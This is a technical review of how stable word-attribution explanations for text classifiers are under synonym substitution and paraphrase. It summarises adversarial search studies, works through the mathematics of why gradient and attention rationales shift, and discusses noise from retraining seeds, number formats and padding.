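| a smart but slow thriller | positive | 0.10 | a better candidate exists |
| a cunning but slow thriller | negative | | reject, the class changed |
| a ingenious but slow thriller | positive | 0.25 | keep |
| a ingenious but gradual thriller | positive | 0.20 | reject, below 0.25 |
| a ingenious but sluggish thriller | positive | 0.35 | keep |

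The program stops when it has replaced a set share of the words. Ivankay and colleagues tried limits of up to 40%. The final correlation in this example is 0.30. The sentence now also has a grammatical error, because the program never replaces "a".

This kind of search is called greedy because it takes the best available step and never undoes an earlier one. For the 45-word news item, it computes at most 720 new rationales, with 45 to rank the words and then up to 15 for each of the 45 words.

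With Integrated Gradients, the ranking step tends to make the program start with the words that the rationale ranked highest. Ivankay and colleagues use all-zero embeddings as the baseline, so hiding a word makes its embedding equal to the baseline and its score zero. Hiding a word with a large score therefore tends to disturb the correlation most. Burger and colleagues deliberately leave the highest-ranked words alone.

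### What TextExplanationFooler found

Ivankay and colleagues ran the program on five datasets: news items sorted by topic, single-sentence film reviews, long film reviews, Yelp reviews with one to five stars, and long news articles labelled reliable or unreliable. They trained six kinds of classifier on each dataset. Three were older designs (a convolutional network, an LSTM, and an LSTM with one attention layer), and three were transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). They tested gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients on all six, and attention on the four that have it.

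The baseline visits the words in random order and replaces each with a random synonym, using the same filters. The search lowered the correlation more than this baseline did for every dataset, classifier and attribution method. Under the two gradient methods, no classifier was clearly more stable than the others.

In one news item, the correlation between the Integrated Gradients scores fell to −0.07, while the classifier's confidence in "World" only went from 0.99 to 0.97. The program replaced "location" with "places", "romania" with "rumania", and "rumsfeld" with "clinton". The second swap only changes the spelling, but the third names a different politician. The film review at the start of the report, which had a correlation of 0.18, comes from the same set of examples and has more defensible swaps.

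Bad substitutes are common in these results. To test whether an attacker could succeed without access to the classifier, Ivankay and colleagues collected the most frequent replacements from half of their test texts and applied them blindly to the other half. This still disturbed the rationales, but the replacements included "cinematographic" for "movie", "whopping" for "great", "wicked" for "bad" and "goldman" for "reuters". A search that rewards large changes in the rationale tends to select such errors in the synonym list. Sentence similarity stayed above 0.7 in most cases, but this is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved, because the similarity check misses many changes in meaning.

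Ivankay and colleagues also switched off parts of the search. When the search took words in random order but chose the best synonym for each, it did almost as well as the full version. When it kept the proper order but picked synonyms at random, it did only a little better than the random baseline. Most of the effect therefore came from choosing among the 15 candidates. The order mattered more when Burger and colleagues ran a similar comparison on LIME. Averaged over their experiments, the change in the ranks of the top words was 3.51 for a fully random search, 4.63 when only the replacements were chosen, and 6.11 when both the replacements and the order were chosen.

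### Attention under attack

Attention in transformers looked more stable than the other pairings of classifier and attribution method. This is the most direct evidence on attention in the worst case, and it is encouraging, but the choice of measure may flatter attention. A Pearson correlation that includes the special tokens can hide large changes among the words. Suppose that two special tokens have weights of 0.4 each in both versions, and four words have these weights:

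| | word 1 | word 2 | word 3 | word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Reworded | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The ranking of the words has reversed completely. Over the four words the correlation is −1, but over all six tokens it is 0.98.

Ivankay and colleagues also attacked each of BERT's 144 attention heads separately, replacing up to 20% of the words. Heads in later layers were less stable than heads in earlier ones, and heads within the same layer were about equally stable. They did not determine why. The result matters when choosing how to compute a rationale from attention, because many attention rationales use only the last layer, which is among the easier ones to disturb.

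They attacked the heads one at a time because they expected the effects to average out across all the heads. If they are right, a rationale that averages many heads will look more stable than the individual heads. That could be an advantage for users, or it could mean that the average has lost the information that changed.

### Substitutes that fit the sentence

TransformerExplanationAttack, the follow-up by Ivankay and colleagues, keeps the ranking step and the greedy replacement but takes its 15 candidates from the masked language model described earlier, a version of DistilBERT. It drops the part-of-speech filter and relies on the model to suggest words that fit.

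Hiding several words at once saves time. In a 100-word text with a limit of 15 replacements, the program hides five at a time and needs three queries instead of 15. Using a small language model as well brings the running time close to that of the older program.

TextExplanationFooler turned the sports headline "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" into "hoodwink at the zou: suis vs. the wave", with a correlation of 0.22. The newer program's version, with "the steelers", reads far better and has a correlation of 0.02.

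Ivankay and colleagues compare the programs by the constant $k$, which divides the change in the rationale by the change in the text. They add up $k$ over the whole range of replacement limits. For most combinations of classifier, method and dataset, this total was higher for the new program by a factor of:

- 1.3 to 1.5 when a sentence encoder measured the change in the text
- 1.5 to 2.5 when the rise in perplexity measured it

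Estimated fragility, $k$, goes up when the rationale moves further, but also when the text changes less, so the relative rises of 0.3 to 1.5 do not mean that the rationales moved up to 150% further. In the news item about a computer chip, the two programs had almost the same correlation, 0.27 and 0.28, yet $k$ was 20 for the new program and 4 for the old one. The new program's average correlations were also lower, so it does find rewordings that change the rationales more, as well as more fluent ones. Some of its larger $k$ values may still come from substitutes that change the meaning.

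### How much a search adds to random replacement

Sinha and colleagues developed a similar program, ExplainFooler, at about the same time. It ranks words by how much removing them changes the prediction, then tries up to 50 neighbours for each. It looks for the largest change, measured either by the ordinary (L2) distance between the two lists of scores or by the shift in their "location of mass", the average position in the text weighted by the scores.

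They used 500 sentences of film reviews from SST-2 and 500 news items, along with some longer reviews. The table gives the average Spearman correlation for Integrated Gradients on SST-2. "Search" is the version that maximises the L2 distance, and "random" picks any candidate that passes the same checks:

| Words replaced | DistilBERT, search | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, search | RoBERTa, random | Hardened BERT, search | Hardened BERT, random |
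|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

For DistilBERT with up to 10% of the words replaced, the correlation fell from 1 to 0.65 with the search and to 0.80 with random candidates. Random candidates therefore produced more than half of the drop. The share of words that stayed in the top half of the ranking was similar, at 0.77 with the search and 0.81 without it.

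Sinha and colleagues trained the hardened BERT on adversarial examples so that its predictions would resist attack. Its rationales were less stable than those of the other two models, so robust predictions evidently do not guarantee stable rationales. The table includes no ordinary BERT for comparison, so it cannot establish whether the training made the rationales less stable.

Sinha and colleagues count negative correlations as zero, which makes rationales look more stable. For example, correlations of 0.4 and −0.4 average 0, but 0.2 after this correction. They also require only the label to stay the same, which has the opposite effect. In one of their examples, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick" and the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57, so some change in the rationale is appropriate.

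Their results for LIME are less reliable because they drew only 500 samples per explanation. Burger and colleagues point out that this is a tenth of the default and makes LIME unstable even when the text does not change. The same numbers also appear twice in the original paper, once as rank correlations and once as the overlap of the top half.

### One to three replacements

Yang and colleagues fixed the number of replaced words, which makes their results easier to read. They drew 500 correctly classified texts of 10 to 100 words, chose substitutes from HowNet, and kept the ones that changed the ranking most. These are the results for BERT after one replacement:

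| Method | Spearman, SST-2 | Top five words kept, SST-2 | Spearman, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 3.87 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 3.45 | 0.91 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.64 | 3.14 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 2.92 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.48 | 2.83 | 0.79 |

Replacing a single word in a short review pushed about two of the top five words out of the gradient-times-input rationale. Replacing two more words lowered the correlation only from 0.48 to 0.42, while the human ratings of meaning dropped considerably, as described earlier. One replacement therefore produces most of the effect with the least damage to the text.

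The paper also reports that 93% of positions changed rank for gradient times input on SST-2. This percentage can be high even when most of the order is preserved. If the lowest-ranked of 20 words moves to the top, every other word moves down one place, so all the ranks change, but the Spearman correlation is still 0.71.

Yang and colleagues conclude that methods based on removing words are more stable than methods based on gradients. Their table does not fully support this, since Integrated Gradients was more stable than removing single words. The five methods ranked in the same order for a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions, but the gaps between them were much smaller.

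### Keeping the probability fixed as well

The search by Yin and colleagues has the strictest condition on the classifier's output. For each of three datasets (SST-2, Yelp and AG News, all reduced to two classes), they picked 100 test texts from each class. Their program visits the words from the highest-ranked to the lowest and replaces each with the synonym that changes the ranking most. It continues until it reaches one of the limits given earlier, which for BERT are four words and a change of 0.1 in the probability. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is the stability score. These are the averages for BERT over three training seeds:

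| Rationale | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.843 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.761 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.002 | 0.115 |
| Gradient times input | 0.336 | 0.559 | 0.390 |
| Random scores | −0.343 | −0.254 | −0.392 |

Gradient norm and gradient times input use the same gradients, yet their scores for BERT on SST-2 are 0.850 and 0.336. How a gradient is turned into a number can therefore matter more than the gradient itself. Much of this gap is specific to BERT, since the two scores for a BiLSTM on the same dataset were 0.860 and 0.692.

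Two random rankings should have a correlation of about zero, but the last row shows the lowest correlation the program finds after trying many rewordings and drawing new random scores for each. With 19 words, the average length in SST-2, random correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so −0.343 is roughly the lowest value expected from nine draws. On Yelp, with 120 words, the figure corresponds to the lowest of about 200 draws, because longer texts give the program more rewordings to try. The search also lowers the scores of methods with a random component, such as LIME, because it selects the runs in which chance produced the lowest correlations.

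Two of the printed examples for BERT exceed the limit on the change in probability, with changes of 0.12 and 0.15. This could happen if the program stops only after crossing the limit and keeps the last replacement. Bad synonyms occur here as well. In one news item, oil reaches a record price per "canon" instead of per barrel, though the rationale hardly changed (its correlation was 0.970).

### Why the result is an upper bound

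A search reports the lowest correlation it found, $r_{\text{found}}$. The true worst case is the lowest correlation over all valid rewordings, so it can only be equal or lower:

$$\min_{x' \in V(x),\ f(x') = f(x)} r(x') \;\le\; r_{\text{found}}$$

A greedy search can easily miss the rewording that changes a rationale most. Suppose swap A moves the rationale by 0.20 and swap B moves it by 0.10. The program keeps A, and the largest change it can then reach is 0.30. Swaps B and C together might have moved the rationale by 0.60, but the program never tries them because B alone moved it less than A.

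The published results contain clear cases where a search missed rewordings that change the rationale more. For RoBERTa on news items, with up to 10% of the words replaced, the L2 search of Sinha and colleagues reached an average rank correlation of 0.73, while their search by location of mass reached 0.68 (a lower correlation means a larger change). For DistilBERT on SST-2, with 10–20% of the words replaced, the location search reached 0.65 and random selection reached 0.64, so the search did no better than random selection by this measure. Neither search minimizes the rank correlation directly, which is one reason it can miss the worst cases.

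A weak search makes any method look more stable than it is. When Yang and colleagues visited the words in random order, the correlation for gradient times input on SST-2 rose from 0.48 to 0.62, although the rationales were no more stable. A paper that introduces a supposedly robust attribution method should therefore test it with several searches and report the lowest correlation for each text.

The bound also assumes that the reworded text is valid. If the program replaces "rumsfeld" with "clinton", the text does not belong to $V(x)$, and the reported correlation can be lower than the true worst case. Searches therefore include some invalid rewordings and miss some valid ones that change the rationale a lot. Checking the selected texts by hand removes the invalid rewordings but does not find the valid ones that the search missed.

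When only one word is replaced, a program can try every possible version. A sentence with ten content words and 15 candidates for each has only 150. If people have checked the candidates beforehand, the lowest correlation is the true worst case for that list of substitutes. This method covers far fewer rewordings than a large search, but it supports a much firmer conclusion about the worst case.

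### Why scores from different searches are not comparable

Three of these papers give Spearman correlations for Integrated Gradients on SST-2, and it is tempting to line them up:

| Search | Classifier | Words replaced | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | DistilBERT | up to 10% | 0.65 |
| Sinha and colleagues | DistilBERT | 20–30% | 0.42 |
| Yang and colleagues | BERT | 1 | 0.71 |
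| Yang and colleagues | BERT | 3 | 0.67 |
| Yin and colleagues | BERT | up to 4 | 0.73 |

Of the searches run on BERT, the one that can replace the most words has the highest correlation. This is probably because of its limit on the probability and its different synonyms, but their effects can't be separated from that of the search's strength. Four words are about a fifth of an average SST-2 sentence, yet the correlation for a similar share of words is far lower in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

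Even the ranking of methods can differ between papers. LIME was the most stable of the five methods that Yang and colleagues tested, with a correlation of 0.92 on long film reviews, but it scored 0.002 on Yelp in the tests by Yin and colleagues. Yin and colleagues used at most 800 samples per explanation, which is probably too few for long texts. Yang and colleagues say only that they used enough. The same name can also refer to different methods. Both papers test a "vanilla gradient", with scores of 0.48 and 0.850 on the same dataset, but one paper uses the gradient times the input and the other uses the gradient norm.

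Success rates are harder still to compare, because they depend on the measure that guides the search and on the threshold for success. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* attacked LIME explanations of patients' symptom descriptions with one program and nine measures. An attack counted as successful if it brought the similarity down to the threshold. With a threshold of 40%, the success rates included:

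| Measure guiding the search | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Kendall | 100% |
| Spearman's footrule | 58% |
| Jaccard overlap | 52% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 18% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 0% |

The explanation method, the classifier and the dataset are the same in every row. The 100% occurs because the paper's formula for Kendall's measure counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, so one word that moves up can shift every word below it.

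Measures that treat a substitute as a new word inflate success rates further. In an example from *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025), a patient who is "really sick" and "worried" becomes "real sickly" and "alarmed". The explanations before and after list the same seven words, apart from the three substitutions. Their Jaccard overlap is 0.40 if the substitutes count as new words and 1 if they count as full matches. Burger gives partial credit based on the similarity of their word embeddings, and gets 0.64. A program that searches for rewordings using the measure that gives 0.40 can succeed just by replacing the words at the top of the list.

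A comparison between attribution methods is fair only if the classifier, texts, substitutes, limits, measure and number of attempts are the same. Results from separate papers can still show which methods tend to do better. For BERT, both Yang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues found Integrated Gradients clearly more stable than gradient times input. Because they used different searches, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

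### When the worst case matters to a user

The worst case matters most when the writer of the text benefits from a misleading rationale. In content moderation, for example, a human moderator may look at the highlighted words to decide whether a post is hateful. Burger and colleagues attacked LIME explanations for 300 hateful tweets, and on average 78% of the top two words stayed in the top two. In the earlier example, "thinking" replaced "liberals" as the top-ranked word, although it doesn't help explain why the post is hateful. The author of a post can choose its wording freely, and the effect of the blind replacement lists suggests that an attacker may not need access to the classifier.

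Patients who describe their symptoms have no such motive, but a search can still reveal that a rationale depends on trivial wording. In the skin-rash example, the two replacements moved "joint" (from the patient's joint pain) from third place to eleventh without changing the predicted disease. *DARE* (2023) found the same lack of robustness on three biomedical datasets when classifiers were not specifically trained to prevent it. However, a hospital cannot use a search to estimate how often this will happen, because the search selects a rewording for its effect, not for how likely a patient is to write it.

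The hospital needs to know how often natural rewordings change the top word. If one in 200 does, a test with 20 rewordings will miss the problem about nine times out of ten, while a service that handles 10,000 notes a day will have about 50 such cases daily. A large sample of ordinary rewordings would measure this frequency better than a search would, but searching first is an efficient way to find out which texts and words to look at.

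One valid counterexample is enough to refute a developer's claim that a rationale never changes under rewording, but failing to find one does not prove the claim, even after a long search.

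## Finding out why a rationale changed

A careful synonym swap can leave the predicted class alone and still push the top word out of the rationale. There are three possible causes:

- The model reached its answer differently, so a faithful rationale ought to change.
- The model's computation barely changed, but the attribution method turned a small difference into a large one.
- The difference is noise, such as rounding error, and would have appeared without any rewording.

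The output alone doesn't show whether the model's reliance on a word has changed. In the toy model from the first section, "superb film" and "splendid film" both score 4, but setting the embedding of "film" to zero lowers the score by 3 in the first text and by 2 in the second. The model therefore relied less on "film" after the swap, as the smaller gradient norm indicated.

### How a gradient changes

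Write $x$ for all the embedding coordinates of a text in one long list, and $\delta$ for the change that a perturbation makes to them. Each entry of the gradient is itself a function of $x$, so for a small step it changes by its own slopes times the step. Ghorbani and colleagues use this approximation to explain why gradient rationales move:

$$\nabla s(x+\delta) \approx \nabla s(x) + H\delta \qquad\qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

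$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In the toy model, $s = u_1v_1 + 2u_2$, the only nonzero second derivative is the one with respect to $u_1$ and $v_1$, which equals 1. The swap lowers $u_1$ from 3 to 2, so the gradient entry for $v_1$ also falls by 1, from 3 to 2.

If a swap changes one word, the gradient of any other word can change only through the part of $H$ that links the two words. That part is zero if the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each word. For a 20-token text in BERT, with 768 coordinates per token, $H$ has about 236 million entries, but software can compute the product $H\delta$ without building the matrix.

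A logistic model is the mildest case. It computes a probability $s = g(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is a fixed list of weights and $g$ is the S-shaped logistic function. Its gradient is

$$\nabla s = g'(w \cdot x)\,w$$

The gradient always points along $w$, and only its length depends on the text. If a rewording lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.95, the factor $g'$, which equals $s(1-s)$, rises from 0.0099 to 0.0475. Every gradient norm becomes 4.8 times as large, while the ranking and the Pearson correlation don't change. Taking the gradient of $w \cdot x$, the score before the logistic function, removes this effect.

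A ReLU network is the opposite case. Its units output $\max(0, a)$, so the score is made of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. Within a piece $H$ is zero and the gradient is constant, but at an edge it jumps. The simplest example is

$$s = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

Moving from (1.01, 1.00) to (0.99, 1.00) changes the score by only 0.01, but the gradient switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The Hessian is zero at both points, so the approximation predicts no change in the gradient. Setting either input to zero lowers the score by at most 0.01 at either point, because the other input can take its place. The gradient is correct at both points, but its switch exaggerates how much the model's reliance on the two inputs changed.

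Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline doesn't help here. Its scores go from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.00), because the line from the baseline never crosses the edge. Averaging the gradient over nearby points, as SmoothGrad does, works better. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the averages are about (0.53, 0.47) before the move and (0.47, 0.53) after it. The order still flips, but the averages are close enough to show that the two inputs were nearly tied.

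BERT uses a smooth relative of ReLU, so its gradient can change quickly but doesn't jump. Swapping a word is a large step in embedding space, and the approximation may be poor over that distance. It is safer to move from the old embedding to the new one in, say, 20 small steps and compute the gradient at each. A steady change in the gradient suggests that the two words interact, while a sudden change suggests a sharp edge in the model's function. The points in between don't correspond to real words, so this is a diagnostic and not a stability test.

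Ghorbani and colleagues also explain why computed perturbations change explanations more than random ones do. In the logistic model, the relative change in the gradient is proportional to $w \cdot \delta$. Suppose the 15,360 weights for a 20-token text all have the same size and $w$ has length 1. Shifting every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction gives $w \cdot \delta \approx 124\varepsilon$, while random directions typically give about $\varepsilon$. A synonym swap can't shift each coordinate independently, which may be one reason random synonyms came much closer to matching synonyms found by search in the experiments on text.

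### Why gradient times input moves more than gradient norm

A swap changes the gradients, and for the replaced word it also changes the embedding that gradient times input multiplies by. Gradient norm doesn't use the embedding in this way. This could explain why gradient times input is so much less stable on BERT. With $g$ for a word's gradient and $e$ for its embedding, the change in its score is

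$$(g+\Delta g)\cdot(e+\Delta e) - g\cdot e = \Delta g\cdot e + g\cdot\Delta e + \Delta g\cdot\Delta e$$

For every word that stays the same, $\Delta e$ is zero and only the first term remains. The new embedding can therefore directly affect only the replaced word, which limits the damage. When one word moved across a whole ranking of 20 in the previous section, the Spearman correlation was still 0.71. For $n$ words it is

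$$1 - \frac{6}{n+1}$$

Yet in the search by Yang and colleagues, replacing a single word lowered the average correlation for gradient times input to 0.48, on texts of ten words or more. Moving one word in the ranking could lower the correlation that far only in a text of exactly ten words. The other words must therefore have changed order among themselves, and only changes in their gradients can have caused that.

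Other results count against the embedding explanation. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the stability gap between the two methods on news items was 0.45 for BERT but only 0.04 for the BiLSTM, although a swap changes the embedding in both models. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the embedding (minus the baseline), yet it was far more stable than gradient times input on BERT.

Cancellation is a more likely cause. With a gradient of (5, −4.8) and an embedding of (1, 1), gradient times input is 5 − 4.8 = 0.2 and the gradient norm is 6.93. If the first entry of the gradient rises by 5%, gradient times input more than doubles to 0.45, while the norm rises by less than 3%. For BERT, gradient times input sums 768 such products per token. Cancellation would do the most harm where the gradients are erratic, which might be why BERT is affected more than the BiLSTM, but these experiments don't test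 that.

To test both explanations on any pair of texts, one can multiply the old gradients by the new embeddings, then the new gradients by the old embeddings, and see which result differs from the original rationale. In the toy model, the old gradients with the new embeddings still give 4 and 3, while the new gradients with the old embeddings give 4 and 2, so the whole change comes from the gradient.

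### How attention weights change

Attention weights come from a softmax, which makes them compete. If $z_j$ is the relevance score of word $j$, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial z_j} = \alpha_j(1-\alpha_j) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial z_j} = -\alpha_i\alpha_j \quad (i \ne j)$$

Raising one word's score therefore lowers every other word's weight. Here is what happens to the three words from the first section when only the second score changes:

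| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores before | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights before | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Scores after | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Weights after | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Word 2 now has the largest weight, and word 1 has lost almost half its weight although its score is the same. Using the slopes alone gives weights of 0.42, 0.52 and 0.06, which move in the right direction but not far enough. A small change in score moves a weight most when the weight is near 0.5, and only about a twenty-fifth as far when it is 0.99.

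The *ratio* between words 1 and 3 has not changed. Word 1 has 7.4 times the weight of word 3 both before and after, because

$$\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = z_i - z_j$$

For a single attention layer, the cause of a change can be tested by comparing the log ratios between the weights of the unreplaced words in the two texts. If the ratios are the same, only the new word's score changed, and the softmax rescaled the other weights. If they differ, the scores of the unreplaced words changed too. The test works on the weights of one head, but not on an average over heads.

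In a transformer the log ratios will usually differ. The score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ come from the two tokens' current vectors. In the first layer, the untouched tokens still have their old vectors, so the scores among them stay the same. But that layer then mixes some of the new word's vector into every token that attends to it. By the second layer, the untouched tokens have new queries and keys:

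$$\Delta z_{ij} = \frac{\Delta q_i\cdot k_j + q_i\cdot\Delta k_j + \Delta q_i\cdot\Delta k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

This may be why Ivankay and colleagues found that heads in later layers were easier to disturb. An LSTM also passes the change along through its running memory. A paraphrase can alter attention in the first layer too, because it moves words to new positions and adds or removes terms in the softmax.

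Even a large shift in the weights may barely change the layer's output, $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$. If words 1 and 2 have nearly the same vector $h$, it hardly matters which of them gets the weight. In the table, only the drop from 0.09 to 0.05 for word 3 would then affect the output. Comparing the layer's output before and after the swap shows whether this has happened. The relative representation stability of Agarwal and colleagues is based on a similar comparison.

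### Blaming the model or the method

In *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) tried to settle the question by leaving the text unchanged and adding noise to the classifier's output probabilities. If explanations still changed, the explanation method would be the cause. They tested LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values, the word contributions that SHAP computes. They applied these to a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on four datasets.

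Noise in the output did not change the rankings or the top five words at any level, while noise in the embeddings steadily lowered the agreement. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is the more likely source of fragile explanations.

The result is weaker than it looks. Tang and colleagues add noise $\varepsilon_k$ to the probability of each class $k$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

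$$\tilde P_y = \frac{P_y + \varepsilon_y}{1 + \sum_k \varepsilon_k}$$

LIME uses the classifier's probabilities for many shortened copies of the text, and the paper does not specify whether each copy gets its own noise. If the copies share the same noise, every probability shifts by the same amount and is divided by the same number. LIME's weights then all scale by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same, or reverses if the divisor is negative. If each copy gets fresh noise, the rankings should have changed drastically, because the noise had a variance of up to 1 and probabilities only run from 0 to 1. The flat results suggest that the copies shared noise, in which case the setup made this result almost inevitable.

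Their second argument is better. They simulated the linear system that LIME solves and computed its condition number, which limits how much the solution can magnify a relative error in the data. It was always below 7 for 20-word sentences and mostly below 13 for up to 40 words, well under the 30 that they take as a warning sign. LIME's fitting step can therefore magnify errors, but only moderately.

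Neither argument applies to gradients or attention. Adding a constant to the output doesn't change its gradient, so the noise test can't measure anything. Small differences in the output can also become large differences in the gradient. The function $s = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $s = x$, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. The model computes attention weights before the output probabilities, so noise in the probabilities can't affect them.

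The attribution method matters for image models. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that for one medical-image classifier, the overlap between highlighted regions was 0.806 with one attribution method and 0.622 with another. For text, there is a similar gap between gradient norm and gradient times input.

Some methods also have their own biases. In *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), plain gradients showed a strong tendency to rank the first token in the text as the most important. The paper finds that such biases can depend on the combination of method, model and training seed. If a rationale changes after the text is reordered, it is therefore worth checking whether the top score stayed in the first position while the tokens moved.

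### Training the same classifier again

Retraining a classifier with a new seed shows how much of a rationale depends on randomness in training. The seed is fixed once a classifier is trained, so this variation isn't noise in the usual sense when comparing two texts. But it matters if someone retrains the classifier between two comparisons, or draws conclusions about BERT in general from one trained copy.

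Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the pretrained network. They compared the top 25% of tokens on texts where both classifiers made the same prediction. They also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose top layers they had reset to random values. These are the average Jaccard overlaps for four networks and four datasets:

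| Method | Retrained classifier | Top layers reset |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

A Jaccard overlap of 0.68 means that the two rationales share roughly 81% of their tokens, which isn't bad. The second column is more troubling because the gradient norm agreed just as well with a classifier that had random top layers, so much of its stability must come from the layers below and perhaps from the words themselves. SHAP did not have this problem. The paper calls the reset copy an "untrained model", but it kept the rest of the trained network, so the result is weaker evidence against the gradient norm than that term suggests.

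Zafar and colleagues suspect that redundancy is one cause. If a review praises a film in five different ways, a classifier can rely on any of them. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a related theorem about features that carry the same information. If equally good models rank two such features in opposite orders, no single ranking can at once rank every feature, be faithful to every model and be stable across retraining. For two interchangeable features, retraining flips the order half the time. The theorem concerns the overall importance of features in a model, not the rationale for one text, but it is a good reason to report near-ties as ties.

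Two classifiers give only a rough idea of the variation. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models for each dataset and kept those whose accuracy didn't differ significantly. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the tokens at each step. Their measure correlates each model's word scores $a_s$ with the average $\bar a_{-s}$ of all the other models' scores:

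$$\text{MCWME} = \frac1m\sum_{s=1}^{m} r\big(a_s,\ \bar a_{-s}\big)$$

The name stands for "mean correlation with mean explanation". The measure gives higher values than comparing the models in pairs, because averaging removes much of the variation between them. If every pair of models has a correlation of $\rho$ and there are many models, the measure is about $\sqrt\rho$, so a value of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between two models. The measure therefore isn't directly comparable with the correlation between a text's rationale and the rationale for its rewording.

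In their simplest experiment, Loncour and colleagues used 10,000 ten-word sentences in which only the name "John" or "James" determined the class. The explanations were almost perfectly stable across seeds. When they trained on the same sentences with the words shuffled, the models were still 100% accurate, but the explanations became slightly less stable. The difference was significant for all but one of the 80 texts. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the models pick up small, irrelevant relations between words, which then show up in the explanations. This experiment shuffled the training data, so it doesn't measure how a fixed classifier responds to a shuffled text.

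They then replaced "James" with random words, so that the absence of "John" was the only reliable sign of the second class. The measure fell to about 0.7 for texts in that class. A rationale can only mark words that are present, and no word in these texts was an obvious one to mark. In both the artificial and real datasets, the type of class affected stability more than shuffling did, and the choice of task affected it most.

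Values are even lower for real articles. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, trained 100 copies of a French language model to tell news from opinion. For four excerpts they plot in detail, the same measure levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. By the square-root rule, the correlation between two individual models would be only about 0.16 to 0.25 on the opinion texts. Agreement fell further when they kept only each model's top word.

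An explanation method with a random component has its own seed, which needs to be tested separately from the model's. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), which explains predictions about students, the importance scores varied widely when the model's seed changed and much less when the explanation method's seed changed.

### Setting a noise floor

A finished classifier should give the same rationale for the same text every time, but its surroundings can change the numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how many texts the computer processes together. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured such effects in 180 text classifiers. Repeating a run under identical conditions gave exactly the same class scores. Changing only the number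 of texts in a batch had very different effects in different number formats:

| Number format | Effect of changing the batch size |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | No label changed in 226,104 comparisons, and probabilities moved by less than 0.00001 |
| bf16, a 16-bit format | The probability of one prediction moved by 56.7 percentage points |

The bf16 figure is the largest change they found, not a typical one, but it shows why stability experiments should use 32-bit numbers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found the same pattern inside larger language models. For two of the three models, changing the batch size moved the internal vectors by a median of about 1% in bf16, while almost all the vectors stayed identical in 32-bit format. The third model's vectors moved by about 0.5% in bf16 and by less than a millionth in 32-bit format. The noise grew little from layer to layer, but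 in bf16 it changed about 5% of each text's ten nearest neighbours. Such noise could also make words with nearly equal scores swap places in a rationale.

Padding all the texts in a batch to the same length can be a bigger problem. Some classifiers in the study by Kasa and colleagues, which were based on GPT-2, padded texts on the left and numbered the positions from the start of the padded text. A 20-token text occupies positions 44 to 63 when padded to 64 tokens, but positions 108 to 127 when padded to 128, so the model receives different position vectors as part of its input. Changing the padded length changed the label in about one in five comparisons for these classifiers, and in none for BERT, which had its padding on the right. Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect if training used the same rule.

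A program can also fail to make the model ignore the padding, an error that *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) reproduces on purpose. With ten padding tokens that each have a relevance score of 0, the attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier example fall to 0.35, 0.13 and 0.05. A paraphrase with more tokens needs less padding, so its rationale would change for this reason alone.

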